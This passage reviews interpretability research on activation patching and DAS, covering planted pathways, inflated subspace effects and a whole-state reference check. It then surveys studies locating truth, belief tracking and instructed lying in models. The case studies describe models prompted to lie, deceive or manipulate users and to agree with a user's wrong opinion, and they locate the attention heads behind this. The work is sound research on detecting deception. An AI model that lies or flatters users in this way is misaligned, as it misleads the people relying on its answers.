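2. Repeat the patched run, but force each of these neurons to stay within its range, one layer after another.
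3. Divide the loss in the answer's margin by the typical margin of a natural run.

If the patched run has a margin of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and natural runs typically have a margin of 3, then HPC = (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A harmless change that affects no later neuron gives an HPC of 0.

The table shows the AUC for finding wrong-mechanism successes. For the last column, the researchers first moved each layer's activity onto a surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural runs with the same answer, which can in principle detect unusual combinations.

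| Model and task | Unit-visible pathways, clamping | In-range pathways, clamping | In-range pathways, fitted surface and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
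| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores for unit-visible pathways are the least informative, because the test detects the same kind of activity that the researchers planted. A silent unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping it almost switches the pathway off, and switching the pathway off is how they defined the label. They treat these scores as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and clamping alone works well on them only for agreement in GPT-2. The fitted surface helps in most cases, but no method they tried worked reliably for gender in Qwen.

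The exact values are also unstable. The table averages over configurations, and pooling the interventions instead lowered the unit-visible scores for gender in GPT-2 to between 0.68 and 0.77. Repeating one configuration on a different graphics processor reduced wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

### How often DAS used the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models and checked how many of its successes were pathway-dominated. The ranges cover the three unit-visible versions.

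| Model | Gender, unit-visible | Agreement, unit-visible | Gender, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% |

On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of the successes worked mainly through unit-visible pathways. Each model still had its own way of choosing the pronoun, but training usually produced a direction that worked through the planted units. On the agreement task, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong, the trained directions in GPT-2 mostly relied on that signal instead.

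They also trained a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the main directions of natural variation or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If these directions contain the genuine signal, any remaining success has to come from somewhere else. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. A researcher who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model stores a second copy of the subject's gender.

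In GPT-2, a training penalty on unusual activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS. On the gender task, the pathway-dominated share of its successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix this problem in restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. This is probably because a penalty can steer training towards the genuine signal only if that signal is available.

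### The same test on unmodified models

A planted pathway shows only what can happen. To see how often ordinary models contain anything similar, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models and measured the share of successful patches with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For standard interventions, including whole-state patching and unrestricted DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

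Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B gave a similar result. When the researchers excluded only one main component and the known DAS direction, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. They think the genuine signal probably extends over more directions than they excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one component excluded, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1. All came from last-token patches, which drove normally active neurons beyond their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they can't switch off an unknown pathway to confirm that it produced the answer. Clamping might also overstate a patch's reliance on unusual activity if other components respond to the clamp, as they do in self-repair.

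The low rate elsewhere is reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. On the planted models, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss the effect that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, which works through the attention of the name movers.

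### How part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole

An effect can also be suspiciously large. In the IOI experiment by Makelov and colleagues, patching one direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen and why training favours such directions.

Let Δ be the difference between the stored state and the receiving state, and let *w* be the gradient of the output score, which shows how strongly the score responds to a small change in each direction. Patching along a direction *d* of length 1 moves the state by (*d*·Δ)*d*. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, this changes the score by

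effect of *d* = (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w*·Δ, the first-order effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions combined have the opposite effect on the output.

In their example, the two runs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0). But the output depends equally on both coordinates, so *w* = (1, 1).

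| What the researcher patches | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| the whole state | 1 |
| the first coordinate | 1 |
| the direction halfway between Δ and *w* | 1.207 |
| the direction perpendicular to that one | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect, although the runs differ only in the first coordinate. Patching along the halfway direction also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate. The extra 0.207 comes from that movement, so it doesn't mean that the direction represents the variable better.

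If θ is the angle between Δ and *w*, patching one direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. This ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output in tasks with two fixed answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At 90 degrees, the dormant-pathway case, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction still does.

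### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching involves no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz use it to measure how large an effect the network itself produces at a location. They call the effect of patching a learned subspace inflated if it exceeds the effect of patching the whole state at the same location.

The correct value is known in advance at a complete cut, a set of states through which all the information that differs between the two runs must pass. One example is the residual stream at every token position of one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and alignment. Another is the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Replacing all the states in a complete cut makes the rest of the computation identical to the run that supplied them. Whole-state patching there therefore has exactly the total effect *T*, the change from swapping the whole input.

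The identity doesn't hold for a single token in the middle of the network, because other positions still carry information from the original prompt. In Pythia-410m, patching two words of a film review produced about 120% of the total effect in two of the middle layers, without any trained direction. In such places, the whole-state effect has to be measured and used as the reference instead of *T*.

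### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the desired word becomes more probable. A direction with a larger effect can therefore lower the loss even after the answer has changed. To test whether this causes the inflation, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different losses, in fourteen models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

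At the readout, training with cross-entropy gave an effect above *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64*T* and 3.00*T*, depending on the model. Replacing cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises departures from each pair's total effect in either direction brought the median to within 3.0% of *T*. Nothing else changed, so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy loss.

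The exception was IOI with twenty possible names, where the best single direction stayed below *T* in every model. The argument for a larger maximum works best when one output direction separates the answers for every pair, as it does when the choice is always between the same two words. With twenty names, different pairs need different directions. In a two-pair example by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the first pair changes the state and the output only along one axis, and the second only along a perpendicular axis. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on both pairs, but no single direction can have an average effect above ½. When they allowed DAS to patch 16 or more directions at once, its effect on the twenty-name task exceeded *T* in every model.

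In six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, with a median excess of 0.14*T*. Training DAS with a squared-error loss toward *T* also inflated the effect, because most single locations produce only a fraction of *T*. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at each location, the learned effect followed it closely.

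Inflation doesn't require training, however. Patching along the difference between class averages, which involves no training, had nearly the same effect as patching the whole state, and so did patching along the gradient direction. Patching along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the whole-state effect. Inflation depends on which direction the researcher patches, and training with a loss that favours larger effects tends to pick an inflated one.

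Much of the inflation inside the models came from changes in attention weights. Holding the later attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect. Patching a learned direction can apparently make later positions attend to a token that would receive little attention under the whole-state patch.

### A three-step check

For any learned effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following comparison:

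1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Also measure how much the location adds when it is patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger of the two as the reference. (They choose the other part on separate training pairs.)
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
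3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also suggest repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of *T*. The first three rows use prompts that begin like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", paired with negative reviews. The last row uses a different sentence about feelings.

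| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share of learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 (exact) | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 12% |

The learned effects alone would make "cherished" look more important than "sweet", but the whole-state reference reverses that order. The learned effect at "very" would also suggest that the model uses that location, although patching the whole state there transfers almost nothing.

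The second part of step 1 helps when the model combines the city and the country in an AND, which denoising either one alone would miss. Subtracting the effect of patching the country alone from the effect of patching both gives the city's contribution.

The check compares effect sizes, so it can't establish that a patch used the right mechanism. In the three-unit network that Makelov's and Wu's groups disagreed about, the supposedly illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state and would pass. The residual-stream direction in IOI has an inflated effect, yet Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence that it carries the name position. Interchange intervention accuracy can also hide inflation, because once whole-state patching gives the expected answer on every pair, a direction with three times the effect can't score higher.

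### Reconciling the measurements

Liu and Chen found almost no out-of-range reliance in most unmodified models, while Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects at about 90% of the locations they tested. The two results are compatible. On a balanced pair of prompts, *T* is about twice the typical margin, because the answer swings from one side to the other. A median excess of 0.14*T* is therefore about 0.28 of a margin, below Liu and Chen's threshold of 1. Much of the inflation also comes through attention, which their test doesn't clamp. A patch's effect can also be inflated while every later neuron stays within its natural range.

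Neither figure estimates how often published DAS results depend on a hidden pathway. The 81% to 100% from the gender task applies to models in which researchers had installed 24 easy alternatives. The 90% counts effects larger than the network's own, and many of these could still run partly through the usual mechanism.

The complete-cut identity guarantees that planted pathways stay inactive when we replace every position of a layer, because the rest of the run is then an ordinary run on the other prompt, where the planted units are inactive by design. Patching the whole state at only one token does not guarantee this, because the rest of the model still holds information from the first prompt.

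### What may carry over to truth judgements

These experiments tried to locate grammatical number, gender, sentiment and other properties that a few words in the prompt usually determine, rather than a belief or the truth of a statement. The algebra is the same for any variable, so a learned truth direction can be inflated in the same way, and whole-state patching is an equally good reference for it. At a complete cut, whole-state patching also checks the code, because it must give exactly *T* for true and false prompts of equal length. But *T* is the same at every layer, so it can't help locate a judgement.

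The measured rates are much less likely to carry over, because even within one model, DAS directions relied on planted pathways far more for gender than for agreement. If a model's truth signal is weak or spread over many directions, training may find another route more easily, but nobody has planted pathways in a true/false task to test this.

The clamping test would also need a different comparison group. It compares a patched run with natural runs that give the same answer, so a component that only writes TRUE in the usual way would pass. With a crossed design, researchers could compare the patched run with natural runs that share its intended truth value and label rule, so the answer word would no longer be a proxy for truth.

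Tanyel and Ayvaz's closest example to a belief comes from work by Konrad and colleagues on moral judgements. In a pretrained model, a probe could detect the moral framing of a text, but the framing lay almost at right angles to the direction that controls the model's verdicts and had no measurable effect on them. The formula for the largest possible effect implies that a trained direction could still make the framing appear to influence the verdict. The same could happen with a truth signal that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use.

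Truth raises a further difficulty that gender and number do not. A sentence's subject can be singular or plural while everything else stays the same, so natural examples of both exist. But the city and the country together determine whether "Toronto is in Japan" is true. If a state encodes the city, the country and the statement's truth value, setting only its truth direction to "true" creates a combination that never occurs when the model judges statements correctly. The counterfactual latent loss then has no suitable natural states to average into a target. Researchers could patch at a later token, where the state encodes the truth value but not the city or the country, although a state that late may contain little more than the answer word.

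## Case studies of truth, lying and belief tracking

Since 2023, several groups have used patching, deletion or steering (adding a vector to a state) to look for truth, lying and belief in language models. Their targets varied, because the target of an experiment depends on what it changes between the two runs.

| Target | What changes between the runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | whether the statement is true | the instruction to label it correctly |
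| An instructed lie | the instruction, from honesty to lying | the statement and its truth |
| A belief attributed to a character | the story about the character, or the character in the question | the model's task |
| An answer that the prompt supports | the facts that the prompt stipulates | what the model learned about the world in training |

When two prompts differ only in whether they include an instruction to lie, the model's truth judgement is the same in both. Patching between them therefore can't locate that judgement, though it can reveal how the model turns it into a wrong answer.

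The beliefs a model attributes to others are distinct from its own. In the Sally–Anne test, a classic psychology task, Anne moves an object while Sally is away. To pass, a model must report where Sally thinks the object is, even though the model has information that the object is somewhere else.

### States at the end of a statement

The Toronto and Chicago experiment by Marks and Tegmark targets the model's own judgement. They ran it on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Three groups of states shifted the answer towards TRUE:

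- states at the city name, which probably encode the city
- states at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, up to layer 15
- states at the end of the prompt, where applying the model's output matrix directly gives "true", "True" and "TRUE" among the top tokens.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the states at the end of the statement store its truth. By that point the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet reached the place where it must answer. The smaller Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Llama 2 70B showed it for cities but not for statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

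The experiment uses no trained direction, which removes one source of misleading effects. But it patches only from the true statement to the false one, and the full prompt contains two labelled examples before the statement, so the state at the full stop could already contain the label that comes next. However, when Marks and Tegmark plotted the states without any examples, true and false statements still formed separate clusters in the 13B and 70B models. The states therefore contain something closely related to truth even when the prompt doesn't call for a label, though a plot can't show that the model uses it.

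To test whether the model uses the probe directions, they trained probes on one kind of statement and used the directions to steer the model on another. They added the direction to the model's states at the end of false Spanish translations, and subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones TRUE, or labels true statements FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones FALSE. The table gives some of the results for the difference between the class averages and for the direction of a probe trained by logistic regression.

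| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller") | difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
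| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The effects in the first row are impressive because the direction came from statements about cities and worked on translations. They are harder to interpret, though, because the difference between the average activations for the likely and unlikely texts changed the 13B model's labels at least as much as the direction from number comparisons did. The likely and unlikely texts assert no facts and differ only in whether the last token is the most probable continuation or the 100th most probable.

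Marks and Tegmark suggest this happens because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations, so steering with either can produce the same labels. Translations with "not" would be a better test. Their correlation is −0.89, so a direction that encodes probability should push the labels the wrong way, while a truth direction should still work.

Probes from different methods classified the translations about equally well, but steering along their directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering along its direction.

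The steering results should be compared with whole-state patching for two reasons. First, the researchers added the direction at every layer of the group. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift can exceed the natural difference between true and false statements. Second, the 70B model responded strongly to steering on the translations, although patching had not shown truth-related information at the full stop of these statements. The effect might come from the last word instead. It might also resemble the cases where Tanyel and Ayvaz found a large effect along one direction even though the whole state transferred almost nothing.

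### Moving a premise

If a state encodes a belief about a statement, changing that state should affect more than the statement's label. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing a premise changes how the model represents a conclusion. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. A later line marks a particular answer as correct or incorrect.

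The experiment used Llama 2 13B and the steering method of Marks and Tegmark. In layers 8 to 14, it shifted the states at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false". A probe along the same direction then gave the probability of the later answer. This probability fell for answers that the premises support and rose for answers that they contradict, by at most about ten percentage points.

This outcome doesn't depend on the model printing TRUE or FALSE, so it is closer to a test of belief than most. Supported and contradicted answers also moved in opposite directions. This rules out the explanation that later tokens merely copied the shift, which should have moved both kinds of answer the same way.

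General disruption is harder to rule out. Suppose the model gives a supported answer a probability of 0.9 and a contradicted one 0.1, and would give both 0.5 without the premises. If the shift merely made the premises unreadable, the probability of the supported answer would fall and that of the contradicted one would rise, just as Schouten and colleagues observed. They have a partial control, because they gave all directions the same length and the direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others. Random directions of that length would be a better control.

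Their probes also responded to irrelevant text. In Llama 2 7B, they replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. Across two datasets, the outputs of probes trained without premises still shifted on average 0.68 to 1.22 times as much as they had with the real premises. Training the probes on examples with premises lowered this to between 0.41 and 0.79. A change in a probe's output can therefore reflect the mere presence of preceding text.

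When a prompt calls a premise incorrect, it is also unclear whether the reading reflects the model's own evaluation of the premise or the prompt's claim, which the model could accept for the sake of the text. Schouten and colleagues found that instruction tuning made OLMo 7B, another open model, respond more strongly to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. They suggest that the tuned model is more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own evaluation. If so, the state at the conclusion would encode what follows from the prompt.

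### Forty-six heads for lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked Llama 2 70B Chat whether simple statements were true. They used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model either to be honest or to lie. On scientific facts, it answered correctly 96.2% of the time under the honest prompt and 4.4% of the time under the main lying prompt. A model without the information would score around 50%, so the lying model must have used it to pick the wrong answer.

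They narrowed down the relevant heads as follows:

1. They copied the outputs of all heads in five neighbouring layers from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 tokens. Layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect and raised accuracy from 2% to 63%.
2. They repeated the patch on 50 scientific statements, leaving out one of the 320 heads in these layers each time. For 46 heads, the omission lowered accuracy.
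3. They patched only those 46 heads, and accuracy on the full set of scientific facts rose to 83%.

Patching the 46 heads worked better than patching all 320. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads push the model away from the honest answer, or that patching so many heads adds noise.

The selection of heads was crude. With 50 statements, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so a head counted only if leaving it out changed at least one answer. A head that shifted every logit difference without changing an answer would have no measured effect. Leaving out one head at a time would also miss two heads that can replace each other. The paper reports no comparison with random sets of 46 heads.

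Even so, patching the heads often worked on other topics and with other lying prompts. With one prompt, it raised accuracy on city statements from 2.7% to 99.1%. But with the main lying prompt, the patched model reached only 40.2% on statements about inventions and 46.0% on chemical elements. Scores this close to 50% could mean the patch stopped the lie without restoring the right answer.

Campbell and colleagues also patched in the other direction, copying the heads' outputs from the lying run into the honest one. The results for statements about companies show why patching in both directions matters. The last two columns of the table give each change in accuracy as a share of the gap between the unpatched honest and lying runs. The honest model's accuracy was 98.4% throughout.

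| The lying prompt tells the model to | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads | Share restored | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| be a "lying, and deceitful" AI | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% | 72% | 93% |
| manipulate the user with wrong answers | 1.6% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 61% | 98% |
| answer in a lying manner | 0.8% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 100% | 20% |
| answer in a deceptive manner | 2.3% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 99% | 3% |

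With the first two prompts, patching the heads breaks honesty more than it restores it. With the last two, patching them restores honesty almost completely but hardly breaks it. The last row resembles an OR, in which the model answers honestly if either the 46 heads or the rest of the model comes from the honest run. A researcher who patched in only one direction could have called the same heads essential or irrelevant, depending on the direction and the wording of the prompt. The contrast is usually weaker on the other topics.

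### What the lying heads might carry

In these experiments, the instruction and the answer word both change while the truth of the statement stays the same. Campbell and colleagues have some evidence that the heads do more than produce the answer word. Most direct contributions to the answer's logits come from the attention outputs of layers 45 to 75, well after the layers that contain the 46 heads. Patching the heads only at the last token raised accuracy on scientific facts to 8.8%, while patching them at the last 15 tokens raised it to 70.4%.

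They also trained truth probes on the heads' outputs in honest runs and tested them in lying runs. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many fell far below chance, to as little as 10%. The model may first judge the statement and then reverse that judgement. But a probe that had learned to predict the upcoming answer would also fall below chance, because the model gives opposite answers in the two conditions.

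A separate deletion experiment removed as much linearly readable truth information as possible from five layers at a time. Accuracy changed most when the information was removed from layers 19 to 23 or from layers 25 to 29. Probing, patching and deletion thus point to roughly the same depth. However, Campbell and colleagues do not establish whether the reversal there concerns truth, the intent to lie or the answer tokens.

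Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied the reversal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each layer, they calculated the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, separately for honest and lying runs. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in late ones. The same thing happened when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion.

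The reversal also happened in a task without any falsehood, in which the model had to describe left and right from another person's position. It may therefore be part of a general way of transforming an answer, and a component that produces it need not represent truth or deception.

Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. A handful of heads in the middle layers had a large effect when patched individually, and patching the strongest few together produced most of the total effect. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The 46-head study lacks this control.

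If the lying runs contain equal numbers of true and false statements, averaging also roughly cancels out the words TRUE and FALSE. A patch that makes the model answer both kinds of statement incorrectly is then more likely to carry the instruction to lie than a particular answer. However, the published score measures the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, relative to the original gap. It reaches 1 when the model no longer prefers either answer, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model lied.

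Patching the strongest heads also made the truth direction rotate more, as it does in lying runs. Yang and colleagues argue only that the rotation and the wrong answer share a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

### Deleting components during a lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, set the outputs of selected components to zero instead of patching them between runs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Another language model rated the answers, giving high scores to convincing lies and low scores to the truth.

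Chat models insert a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. When Huan and colleagues zeroed the MLPs at these tokens, five layers at a time between about layers 1 and 15, the model lied much less and often told the truth instead. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question ("Australia") had the most effect around layer 10, while blocking their attention to words such as "lie" had the most effect around layers 11 and 12. The last token appeared to collect the result around layer 13.

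Zeroing the same MLPs had much less effect when the model was supposed to tell the truth, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens specifically for lying.

The control doesn't quite establish this. The model answers truthfully by default, so anything that stops it from following the instruction would restore the true answer. The same components might be needed to follow other instructions, such as naming a capital on another continent or answering in French. Testing them with an equally demanding instruction that involves no falsehood could show whether they are specific to lying. The perspective-taking results of Yang and colleagues are a reason to run this test.

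Only a few heads in layers 13 and 15 had a large effect when deleted individually. The paper lists head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15, the latter twice. The researchers then deleted heads from across the whole model one at a time, each time choosing the head whose deletion reduced lying most given those already deleted. Deleting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the rate of false answers under the lying prompt to about the rate under an ordinary prompt. In one example with 20 heads deleted, the model gave a mostly accurate description of Jeff Bezos, whom it had called a line cook before the deletions.

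Like conditional co-ablation, this stepwise search can find some backups that single deletions miss. But it doesn't distinguish backups from heads that were already active, and replacing a head's output with zeros can put it well outside its usual range. The answers were not limited to TRUE and FALSE, so the selected heads can't simply write one of two fixed labels.

Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where lying depended on somewhat later layers and again on only a few heads.

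### Tracking what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote down the algorithm they expected the model to use before testing it by patching. They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B Instruct, using 80 examples that it answered correctly. Each example is a short story in which two characters fill two containers with different drinks, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds.

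They hypothesize that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. It stores the labels for the character and the container alongside the drink. When the model processes the question, it uses the labels to determine whether the answer is the first or second drink, then retrieves the word. They call this a lookback.

The hypothesis makes an unusual prediction. Suppose that Bob pours beer in the original story and then Carla pours coffee. In the other story, Carla comes first and pours tea. Both questions ask about Carla's drink, so the unpatched answers are "coffee" and "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story:

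| What the patched state should carry | Expected answer | Layers where the patch gave it |
|---|---|---|
| the position of the right drink (first) | beer | 34 to 52 |
| the drink itself | tea | after 56 |

"Beer" isn't the right answer to either question, so the patch in layers 34 to 52 can't have copied the answer word. The patched state must carry something like "the first drink", which the remaining layers apply to the original story. Few truth experiments make a prediction that separates a variable from the answer this clearly, although the crossed design with reversed labels would.

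Other patches worked only in combination. Finding the order labels at the character and container names required keeping the states at the drinks fixed. Without this step, the patch changed both the stored labels and the labels the model later used to search for them. The two still matched, so the answer stayed the same even though the patched states mattered.

The result was similar when a sentence in the prompt stated that one character could see the other's actions. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only that sentence or only the question and answer tokens had no effect, but patching both together gave the expected answer. Patching one site at a time would miss this joint dependence.

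Prakash and colleagues patched both whole residual-stream states and subspaces that they had trained to produce the expected answers. Training could have found a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. But in the answer experiments, patching whole states gave the same results, so the claim about position doesn't depend on the trained subspace. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, which could still hide an inflated effect in the subspace.

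In these stories, a character either knows what a container holds or is unaware of it, in which case the right answer is "unknown". No character holds a false belief, so the experiment with beer and tea could describe how the model tracks what characters did rather than what they believe. The visibility experiments come closer to belief, because they concern what a character could have learned. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, a separate collection of stories.

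None of this locates the model's own beliefs. Researchers could check how separate these are from the beliefs it attributes to Carla by asking, after a patch, what Carla believes and what the container really holds. If only the first answer changes, the patched state carries a belief attributed to Carla.

### A patch that may carry the answer itself

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied questions in which the prompt contradicts common knowledge, such as by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, the models' Yes/No answers agreed with the prompt between 35% and 52.5% of the time. In every model, a linear probe at the last token recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time.

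The answer format also mattered. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 26.3% when asked a Yes or No question about whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% when asked to choose between two options for the direction of cause and effect. Ding and Zhang argue that the model encodes the right answer but fails to express it as a Yes or No. They acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question format.

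In one patching experiment, researchers took the 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong and replaced the last token's state at layer 27 with the state from a matching question that agreed with common sense. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.571, well above the result with states from random prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the full state carries enough information to correct many of the answers.

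The patch's location makes this evidence much weaker. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so layer 27 is either the last or the next to last, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1. If it is the last, the output depends only on the patched state, so the patched run must give the model's answer to the question that supplied the state. A score of 0.571 would mean only that this answer happened to be right for 24 of the 42 questions. If layer 27 is the next to last, one more layer can still use the original prompt, but the state probably already contains most of the answer.

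Accuracy started at 0 because the researchers selected only wrong answers, so any change that made the model choose randomly between Yes and No would raise it to about 0.5. With 42 questions, a 95% interval around 0.571 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. The low scores with random states make simple randomness a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the patch carried anything beyond a Yes or No.

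Ding and Zhang also tested single directions at this layer. Removing the direction that best distinguished questions with opposite answers shrank the difference between their output distributions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the state along the chosen direction changed accuracy by at most 0.025. Because that direction was built from questions with opposite answers, at such a late layer it may encode the Yes or No the model is about to output. The removal therefore doesn't show that the model used a separate causal judgement.

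The study does examine questions that the model gets wrong, which is an advantage. A better patch could take its state from the same question in the two-option format, which the model nearly always answers correctly. Patching at an earlier layer, before the answer options appear, would make it less likely that the state already contained the answer. Even a successful patch would concern what the prompt supports rather than what the model believes, since the model may still represent smoking as a cause of cancer.

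### How the designs compare

The table compares the studies on the four ways patching can mislead. "Separate from the answer" means the study's design can distinguish its target from the word the model is about to output.

| Study | Is the target separate from the answer? | Directions tested | Treatment of compensation | Check on subspaces or directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, patching | no | true into false | none | not needed, whole states |
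| Marks and Tegmark, steering | no, and truth matches text probability | both | none | other topics, but no whole-state reference |
| Schouten and colleagues | partly, through the effect on a later statement | affirmed premises towards false, denied ones towards true | none | several directions of equal length |
| Campbell and colleagues | partly, since the heads act well before the output | both | joint patching, but no search for backups | not needed, whole head outputs |
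| Yang and colleagues | partly, if the averages are balanced | lying into honest | joint patching and random heads | not needed, whole head outputs |
| Huan and colleagues | partly, since answers are open-ended | deletion only | stepwise deletion can expose backups | not needed, whole outputs |
| Prakash and colleagues | yes, for a drink's position in the story | from the altered story into the original | some states held fixed or patched together | whole states give the same answers |
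| Ding and Zhang | no | correct answers into wrong ones | none | random and unrelated directions |

The most widely supported claim is that a small number of attention heads in the middle layers help turn an instruction to lie into a false answer. Campbell and colleagues support it by patching in both directions, by probing, and by removing truth information. Huan and colleagues support it by deleting heads. Yang and colleagues add a random-head control and use the same Llama 3.1 model as Huan and colleagues, so researchers could compare the two sets of heads directly. The claim concerns instructed lying, and none of these tests establishes that the heads hold the judgement the model lies about.

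The best-supported location for a model's own judgement is the end of the statement, in Llama 2 13B. Whole-state patching, steering across topics and the effect of premises on later answers all support this location. However, the steering experiments use nearly the same method, and neither fully separates truth from the alternatives. The account of how models track characters' beliefs rests on several different patching experiments whose results match an algorithm stated in advance. It is the most precise of these results, but it concerns beliefs the model attributes to someone else.
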